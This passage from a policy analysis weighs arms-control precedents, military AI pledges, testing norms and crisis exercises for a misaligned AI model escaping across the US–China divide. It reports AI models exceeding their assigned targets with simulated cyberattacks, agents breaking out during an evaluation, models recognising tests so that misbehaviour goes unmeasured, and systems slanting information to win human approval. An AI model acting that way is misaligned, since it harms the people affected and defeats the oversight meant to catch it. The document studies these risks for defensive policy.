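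### The naval agreement and its proposed successor

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. The negotiations took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the naval staffs, who treated the talks as a practical matter and conducted them away from political attention.

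Raynova's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2016) also summarises the agreement's practical rules. Ships must stay well clear of each other, and a ship watching the other side must keep far enough away not to endanger it. Crews may not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. A captain can take most of the actions these rules govern without an order from his capital. The agreement therefore does cover events that no government ordered, as long as a person in uniform is responsible for them.

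The Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best record of the four. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials counted eight incidents in which Soviet ships and aircraft had allegedly broken the rules around one American ship, the *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review meeting in protest, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the review existed to deal with violations, and the Americans went to Moscow (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the United States raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, the harassment stopped. The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said that incidents were far less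 frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman spoke for one of the parties, but his administration had little reason to flatter the Soviet navy.

The agreement works through the chain of command. Under the U.S. Navy instruction, a ship that may have witnessed a violation reports it by message, and headquarters can raise it with the Russian naval attaché shortly afterwards. A detailed written report follows within 15 working days, preferably with video, and the two delegations discuss it at the next review. If the complaint is justified, the other navy can order its captains to behave differently. That last step is unreliable with a misaligned system, because an order to stop may not change what the system does.

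The agreement is also weakest against actors that hide. It covers submarines only on the surface, where other crews can see them. A model moving through a network is hard to see, like a submerged submarine.

The autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre modelled on this one also draws on maritime prize law, the old rules on which ships a warship could seize and how it had to treat their crews. Captains were out of contact with their governments for long periods, as a drone may be, and prize law set out what they could do in the meantime.

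The CNAS paper looks for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, a government might announce that its autonomous vessels will never fire first but will fire back. If every navy did the same, each would have a good reason to hold its fire, and the arrangement could be stable without enforcement. The paper also suggests marking vessels with lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and keeping them out of some disputed areas. CNAS returned to the subject in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which concerns uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

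Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that military rules and agreements can fail. Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. The United States and China have signed two agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, including one in 1998 that set up maritime consultations, but incidents have continued.

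An ordinary autonomous vessel is in one way easier to hold to a rule than a human crew, because engineers can write the rule into its software, whereas a captain may lose his temper. This advantage disappears if the vessel carries a misaligned system that does not reliably follow the rule. The incentive to follow the rule also weakens. A navy hesitates to fire first because it fears retaliation, but a system with other aims may give no weight to what its owner would lose.

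The proposal would keep some of its value, because its rules would help with detection and, for a while, containment. If both navies know how a vessel is supposed to behave, both can see when it breaks the rules, perhaps before its owner's engineers have found anything wrong. The rival can then demand that the owner withdraw every vessel running the same software, and the owner can usually comply while the vessels still respond to recall. The rules would do little in the civilian variant, because lookouts cannot see a company's model move across a network.

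### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm with contaminated shoes. The Swedes found no leak at Forsmark. Wind patterns and the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a Soviet reactor. Moscow announced the accident only that evening, after Swedish diplomats had begun asking questions.

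Nobody had ordered the explosion at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government knew about it well before Sweden did but was unwilling to report it. States responded within months. The General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, and according to the IAEA it entered into force on 27 October.

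The convention applies to an accident at a listed type of nuclear facility if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The state concerned must "forthwith" notify the states that the release might affect, either directly or through the IAEA. It must then share what it knows about where the accident happened, what caused it and how it is likely to develop, update this information, and answer questions as far as it reasonably can. Every party must name a contact point that is always available.

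The convention is a useful model for the civilian variant because it covers the activities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction. The fact that a private company runs a reactor doesn't excuse the government from reporting an accident there. An AI agreement modeled on the convention would make the originating government responsible for reporting an escape from a company's servers. The government would still depend on the company to tell it about the escape, which is the gap in domestic rules that Triolo identified.

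The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires governments to report accidents at power stations but lets them choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Article 1 covers facilities such as reactors and waste stores but not weapons, and under Article 3 states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty does not cover. Governments would probably want the same division for AI, with a duty to report accidents involving commercial models and discretion over those involving secret military ones.

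The convention has no penalty for a late notice. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that had most probably come from the southern Urals, and Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to be dangerous, so Russia may not have been in breach, but its neighbours learned about the release from their own instruments, as Sweden had in 1986.

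### A lost notice and two unanswered calls

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators took it for a possible American missile. Norway had sent notice in advance, and the University of Oslo's Oslo Nuclear Project says Norwegian officials were shocked when a Russian media report alleged that the Russian military had shot down a missile. According to the Nuclear Museum, the message was lost, most likely through a bureaucratic error, so nobody told the radar crews. An official may instead have registered the letter but failed to notice that this rocket was much larger than the hundreds Norway had launched from the same site before.

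Accounts differ on how dangerous the episode was. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* presents it as a narrow escape from nuclear war, though Russia fired nothing. Whatever the danger, an honest notice from a friendly government about a harmless event failed to reach the crews on duty. Nobody had to confirm that they had received it, so Norway had no sign that anything was wrong.

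A misaligned system would make this kind of failure more likely. The Norwegian letter went out before the launch and concerned one rocket range. A notice about an escaped model would go out in the middle of the incident. It would have to pass from a company to its government, then to the rival government, and then to whoever runs the affected banks, hospitals or cloud services, and it could be lost at each step. The system might also delete or delay messages on networks it had entered. And if governments reported every minor AI incident, officials might treat a serious report as routine. Requiring the defenders themselves to confirm receipt over a separate line would guard against several of these problems.

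Communication failed in a different way when China did not take American calls. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing there, and for hours US officials could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

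In both cases the equipment worked and somebody chose not to use it. Hostility alone doesn't explain this, since Winkler notes that Austin had talked with his Russian counterpart for an hour in the spring of 2022, while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Chinese officials may have been showing displeasure or waiting for their leaders to settle on a position, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

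The reason for a government's silence matters in the test case. If silence is meant to show displeasure, it loses its purpose once both governments accept that nobody ordered the intrusion. But they would not know this in the first hours, when the affected state would be angry and might well refuse to talk. If officials stay silent because they have no agreed position, a misaligned system makes matters worse, since the originating government may need days to learn what its own company's model has done. On balance, an unanswered call looks more likely at the start of such an incident than later, when the system may already have spread. Governments could reduce the problem by allowing technical staff to acknowledge a message and exchange facts before their leaders decide what to say.

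### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

The agreements of 1971 and 1986 are the closest precedents because a hazard is enough to trigger their duties, without proof of anyone's intent. A government can report a damaged reactor without admitting hostility, and its neighbours can take precautions without first deciding whether to blame it. An AI incident agreement would also need duties that don't depend on intent. However, the two agreements are hard to apply to AI because of what they expect a government to know and do.

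| What the agreements require | Warhead or reactor | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice (1971 and 1986) | The owner's staff usually discover quickly that something is wrong | The system may hide its activity from its operator |
| An exact location (1986) | One place, which investigators can visit | Perhaps many machines in several countries, and the list may change |
| A forecast of how the accident will develop (1986) | Physics and the weather decide it | It depends partly on how the system reacts to the response |
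| Making the hazard harmless (1971) | The owner's specialists know the weapon and can work on it | Some copies may be on machines that only another state can enter |

The analogy between nuclear accidents and escaped AI models is weakest when a state tries to conceal what happened. The Soviet Union could not have kept Chernobyl secret, because fallout crosses borders and anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A neighbouring state has no comparable instrument for detecting an escaped model and can only search its own networks.

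A less obvious problem is that an AI system, unlike fallout, can adapt to a warning. A capable model with access to the defenders' messages could learn which of its copies they had found, and move or disguise the rest. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lets states use the information they receive without restriction unless the sender has supplied it in confidence. For an AI incident, confidentiality would have to be the norm, at least until the defenders had acted. But secrecy makes warnings slower to reach the people who run the affected machines, and the Norwegian case shows how easily a warning can fail to reach the right people even without it.

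It is hard to say when an incident is over if the AI model involved can be copied. The convention calls on states to report the actual or foreseeable end of an emergency. Engineers can measure whether a reactor is still releasing radiation, but they may never be certain that they have removed every copy of a model. A duty to report would therefore have to continue for some time after the system appeared to be gone.

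These differences are matters of degree. A model that has misbehaved but is still running on its developer's servers is similar to a malfunctioning reactor, since the operator knows where it is. The comparison weakens as the operator loses control of the model, so the timing of the notice matters even more than it does for a nuclear accident. The 1986 convention applies when a release is "likely to occur". An AI agreement could likewise require notice as soon as a developer can no longer tell what its model has done or where its copies are, without waiting for proof that the model has reached another country.

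## Human-control pledges and testing norms against experiments on AI models

States use hotlines and notices after something has gone wrong. Pledges of human control and exchanges on testing could help earlier, because a pledge limits what an AI system can do and an exchange may reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone deploys the system. Experiments are also more directly relevant to these two measures. Researchers can't stage an international crisis to see whether a hotline works, but they can put a model in the same situation many times and count how often it misbehaves.

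### The declarations on military AI

The most detailed norm is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It is voluntary and not legally binding. It covers software that helps commanders make decisions as well as software that guides weapons. Endorsing states say they will test these systems rigorously for well-defined uses and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. A government would need that ability in the military variant of the test case.

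More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, but China has not. In October 2023, Beijing proposed the Global AI Initiative, which *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) describes as China's own alternative.

The first version of the American text included a request that states keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The revision left out this request. The word "informing" extends human control to the warnings and assessments a leader relies on. A deceptive system could do great harm by corrupting them.

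The intergovernmental REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits have produced further texts, none of them binding. The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action of September 2024 brought back the sentence about informing and executing nuclear decisions. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not. Support shrank at the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, where Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document and that the United States and China did not sign.

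A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Another, in December 2025, dealt with AI in nuclear command systems. Both are recommendations, although much of the law the 2024 resolution mentions already binds states. China still favours working through the UN. In November 2026 it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands backing multilateral governance of military AI and a UN role in it, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays the South China Morning Post.

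In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). They also said that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). This was a political statement with no means of verification, and its only specific provision concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. That provision does not cover a model that filters satellite warnings before they reach the president, or one that picks targets for conventional missiles.

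### The Shenzhen understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. He referred to AI as "SI", for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him.

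Bessent's descriptions of the agreement do not quite match. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover even a decision to jam a single radio. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. On the narrowest reading, a commander would have to approve the start of a campaign but could leave the rest to the software.

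No published text settles which version is right. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike.

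Trump's remarks add little. He told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. He told NBC that guardrails were good, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

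In the Chinese account, by contrast, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The report presents this as Xi's statement rather than a joint decision and does not mention military decisions. Centrum.cz also found no limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) records that Xi had already called for human control of AI in similarly general terms at the White House on 24 September.

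Bessent may have overstated what Xi accepted, or China may have agreed in private and chosen not to say so. His claim is plausible, since China had accepted the narrower statement on nuclear weapons two years earlier. But the understanding rests on one official's television interview, and a Chinese or American officer who wanted to object to an autonomous system would have no text to cite.

Xi's formula is vaguer than Bessent's but covers more. It concerns AI in general, so it would apply to a company's model as well as to a weapon.

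| Commitment | What it covers | Form | US and Chinese support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI, including decision support | Published, not legally binding | United States only |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Military AI, including the information behind nuclear decisions | Published, not legally binding | United States only |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Published political statement | Both |
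| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | "Major" military actions, or perhaps all military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | Both, according to Bessent |
| Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, 2026 | AI of every kind, without detail | Xinhua's account | China |

### How a promise between governments can limit a machine

A pledge to keep humans in control of weapons can constrain a misaligned system by changing how a government builds its command network, even though the system itself will not obey the pledge. Suppose a missile can launch only when two officers turn keys in a circuit that is not connected to any computer network. A model on the military's network then cannot launch the missile, whatever its aims. This protection works even if nobody has noticed the model misbehaving, whereas a hotline or an incident notice helps only after someone has noticed. It also limits the direct damage a model can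 do, which a call between leaders cannot.

A human-control pledge offers much less protection if the software can fire a weapon and only an instruction tells it to wait for approval. The pledge then holds for as long as the software follows that instruction, which a misaligned system may not do. A rival cannot easily tell from outside whether a government relies on such an instruction.

Governments have their own reason to choose the physical barrier for nuclear weapons, because a machine that could launch a missile without permission would endanger its owner too. The incentive is weaker for conventional weapons, where speed helps win battles. Lonergan writes that both countries see a trade-off between military AI's advantages and risks. According to CCTV News, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy in early 2026 to make American forces "AI-first". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic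 Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces also want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary.

For conventional weapons, the protection a human-control pledge offers depends largely on what the human must approve. If a commander authorises an operation once and a model then selects two hundred targets, the commander has been "involved", but a misaligned model still has two hundred chances to do harm. The model would need a person's approval for each harmful choice if an officer had to confirm every target. Bessent's narrowest wording would allow a single authorisation for the whole operation, so it would do little to contain the system in the military variant.

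A human-control pledge by the affected state is also useful. If an intruding model set off alarms in that state's warning network, an automated defence might fire back within seconds, whereas an officer could wait, call someone or question the warning. In September 2026, the news site AsiaOne reported proposals by American and Chinese security experts, who warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. An automatic response would leave no time for that decision, so human control in the affected state protects against escalation even when it does nothing to stop the intruder.

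These norms mostly don't cover civilian AI models. When a company's model breaks into a hospital's network, nobody has made a military decision, so nobody has broken a pledge about military decisions. The pledge becomes relevant only if the model goes on to reach weapons or the systems that control them. A physical barrier then works as well against a company's model as against a military one.

American companies have also made promises that apply earlier. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state agency's report quoting the White House, describes commitments by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. By the end of December 2026, they are to hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They are to have minimum standards for internal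 controls in place by 31 January 2027.

That last item is closer to the prevention stage of the test case than anything in the military declarations, but the companies have so far promised only a timetable for the controls. The commitments are voluntary and cover only American firms. They can make an escape less likely, but they give China no right to see an auditor's findings, so Beijing would have little reason to believe a denial if an escape happened.

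### What the person in charge knows

A pledge of human control assumes that the human understands the situation well enough to refuse. CCTV News, relaying a CNN report of September 2026, describes a case in which that assumption nearly failed. American forces were preparing to intercept and board a merchant ship that an intelligence report had linked to nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the intelligence report and found that an analyst had prepared it with help from a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo.

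CCTV is a Chinese state broadcaster and has no reason to play down an American mistake. If the account is right, a person stopped the operation, as the pledges intend. He could do so because he checked the evidence behind the report. If he had only read the report and approved the boarding, the forces would have boarded the wrong ship even with a human involved in the decision.

The chatbot in this case made an error, but a misaligned system could make such checks harder by selecting or wording its information so that the officer approves its recommendation. Training can unintentionally push models in this direction. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made systems more convincing but no more accurate.

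Adding reviewers does not help much if they depend on the same source. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer who checks a harmful recommendation against separate information approves it by mistake 10 per cent of the time. Two officers who check separate sources would both approve it about 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they both read the same summary written by the model, the second officer will usually repeat the first one's mistake, and the figure stays near 10 per cent. It could be far higher if the model has written the summary to persuade.

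Separate checks are less likely in wartime. Liao warned in his VOA interview that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and that governments should develop them before such an error happens.

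A more useful pledge would therefore cover the information as well as the decision. An American sentence from February 2023, since discarded, already covered both for nuclear weapons. A government could carry out such a pledge by keeping at least one source of warning, such as a radar and its crew, entirely outside the AI system. It could also require that the model recommending an action not be the only source of evidence for it. The United States and China could agree on either rule without revealing how their models work, although neither could easily verify that the other was following it.

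### Language models playing leaders

Human control also matters when an AI system only gives advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model could choose from actions ranging from surrender through diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war.

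At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often provoked a counter-threat than compliance.

These results are a good reason not to give a model launch authority, but they don't show that the models were misaligned. Payne gave the models the role of a leader in a contest, and a model that fights hard to win may just be playing that role. No real lives were at risk, and the models may have treated the crisis as a game. Developers have since released more capable models, which could behave more or less aggressively.

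A researcher would have to vary a model's instructions to find out whether escalation reflects the model's own aims. If it uses nuclear weapons when told to win by any means, but not when told to avoid nuclear use above all else, it is following orders. If it uses them despite the second instruction, that is evidence of misalignment. But a misaligned model might also avoid escalation throughout a crisis because a war would interfere with its aims.

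Two well-aligned models, each serving its own government, could therefore give advice that leads to a war both governments would regret. Giving a person the power to reject the advice is a direct remedy, because a well-aligned model does not try to get around a refusal. The danger here is human miscalculation aided by a machine, which the pledges of 2024 and 2026 address much better than they address the test case.

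### Sharing the results of tests

Only one of the four groups of measures, exchanges on testing, is aimed at the behaviour of the AI system itself. Shoker and colleagues (2024) argue that states will not agree on rules for AI without shared evidence, because each could otherwise bluff about what its models can do.

One proposal is for governments to exchange the results of two kinds of test. In red teaming, people attack a model or try to make it cause harm, to discover what it is capable of. An evaluation measures a model's abilities or safety with a fixed set of tasks, so that testers can compare models. Governments could also hold joint red-team exercises in private, much as diplomats hold war games. If trust grew, they could exchange the prompts the testers used.

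Sharing test results requires states to disclose less than letting others inspect the model would. Shoker and colleagues point out that test results describe what a model does and reveal little about how its developer built it. Even allies hesitate to disclose more than test results.

Sharing test results before an incident could also help with attribution. If a government has disclosed a flaw, such as a misaligned model's tendency to attack computers outside its assigned task, and a later incident fits that flaw, the government's claim of a malfunction becomes more credible. Like an early notice, such a disclosure is hard to dismiss as an excuse. However, it would also give a dishonest government an alibi, since an agency that wanted to attack a rival could use the flawed model and blame the flaw. Disclosure would help most if the government also restricted the model until its developers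 had corrected the flaw.

Testing norms also face practical obstacles. In 2024, Shoker and colleagues suggested that the states that endorsed the 2023 declaration exchange red-team findings and evaluation results, but those states do not include China. They also warned that testing gives only a partial view of a large model, because testers cannot try everything that might bring out a dangerous ability. Researchers have since found that some models can tell when they are being tested, which is a more awkward problem.

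### Models that recognise a test

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason, before acting, about written principles against "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then ran it through 26 evaluations, made up of more than 180 scenarios, that differed from those in its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

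This improvement may not carry over outside the tests, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be facing a test. In one training run, the rate of this awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common and unawareness made them more common, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the test.

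Simple arithmetic shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose that a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test and 1 per cent of the time when it does. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of the runs, then:

Measured rate of misbehaviour = *a* × 1% + (1 − *a*) × 10%

With awareness at 2 per cent, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8 per cent, close to the true rate. At 20.6 per cent awareness, they would measure 8.1 per cent, still a fair guide. At 90 per cent, they would measure 1.9 per cent and miss about four-fifths of the misbehaviour. The misbehaviour values are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The level of awareness that Apollo and OpenAI found was not high enough to make tests worthless, and its rise over a single run is more worrying.

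By the same argument, most of the 97 per cent drop in covert actions would be real if the trained model recognised only a fifth of the tests, because that recognition could not have removed much more than a fifth of the covert actions. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so its true awareness could be higher than its written reasoning shows.

When rivals exchange test results, a bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a model attacks the wrong target in a test, it can do so and sometimes will, but a model that behaves well may either be safe or have recognised the test. A government that receives good results from its rival should ask how realistic the tests were and how often the model's output mentioned being tested, as well as what the score was.

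### Simulated attacks and a shelved release

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The tests took place in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust, on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of the runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 per cent.

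The first stage of the test case begins with very similar behaviour, since a model that goes outside its assigned targets could do so across a border. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, also completed such attacks at more than four times the rate of the older one. Part of this increase may reflect greater skill, because the rate counts only successful attacks, and GPT-6 Astra might have finished attacks that the older model could only start. The cause of the increase makes little difference to the affected state, but developers would respond differently to a model that had become more willing to exceed its task.

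The figures were measured with the filters, one layer of protection, switched off. They therefore reflect the attacks the filters have to block, not how often users of the released product would see such an attack. A model that had escaped to other machines might run without the filters.

These rates also indicate how many runs a testing norm would have to require. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 9 runs if it occurs at GPT-6 Astra's rate, about 47 at GPT-5.6 Sol's, and about 750 if it occurs in 0.4 per cent of runs, the rate that remained in the Apollo experiment. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the model does not recognise the test. If an agreement only required states to "test for unauthorised behaviour", they could comply with a few runs that would miss all but the most common failures. The agreement would need to specify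 the number of runs, the kind of environment, and which safeguards are on or off.

Test results can also change what a company does. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the best available evidence that testing can work at the prevention stage, because the company gave up the release after finding the type of behaviour that matters in the test case.

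One shelved release does not show how many faults tests miss, because a model that passed by recognising its tests would have been released without anyone knowing about its faults. OpenAI could also still run GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and a misaligned model can escape from a developer's servers as well as from a customer's. Testing carries this risk too, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation. A testing norm should therefore cover how developers isolate a model while they test it, and should apply before internal use as well as before release.

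The CNAS paper raised the objection that a rival who learns to test better will field better weapons. That objection is weaker for tests of whether a model stays within its assignment. Testing whether a missile hits its target helps the rival's army, but these tests also protect the other country, because the rival's model is then less likely to attack it. They can still add to the rival's military strength, since commanders will use a model more if they trust it, but the two governments' interests overlap more here than they do over weapons tests in general.

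Rival governments would still need to be careful about what they exchange. Shoker and colleagues propose that governments eventually share their test prompts, but a model is more likely to recognise a test if its developer has trained it on those prompts. Governments could instead share their methods and the failures they found, and keep some scenarios secret for later use. They would also have to withhold the details of successful attacks, which would help attackers as much as defenders.

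Secret military models remain the hardest case. The British institute tested a civilian model that its developer had made available. No rival will get such access to a model inside a command system, so China and the United States would each have to trust the results the other reported. A government could make its reports somewhat more credible by building the military system on a commercial model that outside institutes had already tested, and by naming that model. Those tests would not cover changes the armed forces made afterwards, including the permissions they gave the model.

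## What crisis exercises and response plans show

Tests on AI models give some idea of how a system might misbehave, but not of how governments would respond. Some researchers study the response by giving officials and experts an invented crisis and recording what they recommend. Others have written plans that set out what a government would need to stop a system after it has escaped. The exercises and plans deal mainly with the later stages of the test case, from attribution to containment.

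### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The exercise closest to the test case comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe Robot Insurgency, a scenario they ran four times over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run took two hours and required no preparation.

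In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, there are disruptions across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The players must advise the president even though the intelligence agencies cannot say who is responsible.

The second turn is set one week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

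This is much later than the start of the test case. By the time RAND's players know what they are facing, prevention and early containment have failed. The players also do not know where the agents came from, and they want a reliable way to find out who built or owned them.

### Confronting China or cooperating with it

In all four runs the players argued about who had carried out the attack, because their recommendations depended on the answer.

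| Suspected source | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

The players saw confrontation and cooperation as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly ask Beijing for close help in securing the world's networks while rushing forces towards Taiwan. China would see the forces moving and might think the request was a trick.

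Some kinds of cooperation are possible during mobilisation, so "mutually exclusive" is too strong. Governments can talk while their forces are on alert, as Washington and Moscow did over the hotline during the 1967 Middle East war. Two governments that distrust each other could also exchange a list of infected machines. Deeper cooperation is much harder to combine with mobilisation. If American engineers examined a Chinese network, or the two countries timed their shutdowns together, each would learn things about the other that would help it in a war.

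The test case is harder than any in the table because it falls between two rows. If a model escapes from a Chinese company, the attack comes from China but the Chinese government has not ordered it. The first technical evidence to reach Washington would probably point to Chinese servers, which would push the United States towards confrontation when it needed cooperation. RAND's players came close to this problem when they asked for separate capabilities to trace an AI agent's origin and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. The president could choose the wrong policy even if investigators traced the model correctly, because its origin would not show whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack.

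A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how sure a government should be that China ordered the attack before confronting it. Let *p* be the probability that China did. Suppose that cooperating with a guilty China does 1 unit of harm, and that confronting an innocent China does 3 units, because it could start a war and lets the AI system spread in the meantime. The expected harm is then *p* × 1 from cooperating and (1 − *p*) × 3 from confronting, so confrontation is better only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

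The government can also delay the choice while investigators work. If waiting causes a loss of 0.3 units and the investigators then find the right answer, waiting is the best option whenever *p* is between 30 and 90 per cent. If the loss is 0.6 units, that range shrinks to between 60 and 80 per cent, and at 0.75 units it disappears. When a system is spreading by the hour, waiting does more harm, so the government may have to choose before it knows who is responsible.

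The players' own reasoning followed this pattern. They said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. Faster attribution would help, and players in all four runs recommended investing in it. So would anything that made waiting less costly. The players identified several steps of this kind, which they thought right whoever was responsible:

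- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, including command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

The United States could take all of these steps without asking anyone, which makes them attractive in the first hours. But a country that suddenly seals off its military networks and takes data centres offline may look as if it is preparing for war. A short notice to Beijing explaining the steps would take little effort and would be useful whether or not China was responsible.

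### The channels the players wanted

Players in all four runs said that responding to a rogue AI agent would require international cooperation, including with China. They thought it would help to open a back channel to Beijing about this danger before any crisis, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with it and have a way to coordinate a response. They also wanted diplomatic plans prepared in advance, because governments would struggle to arrange cooperation in the time the scenario allowed.

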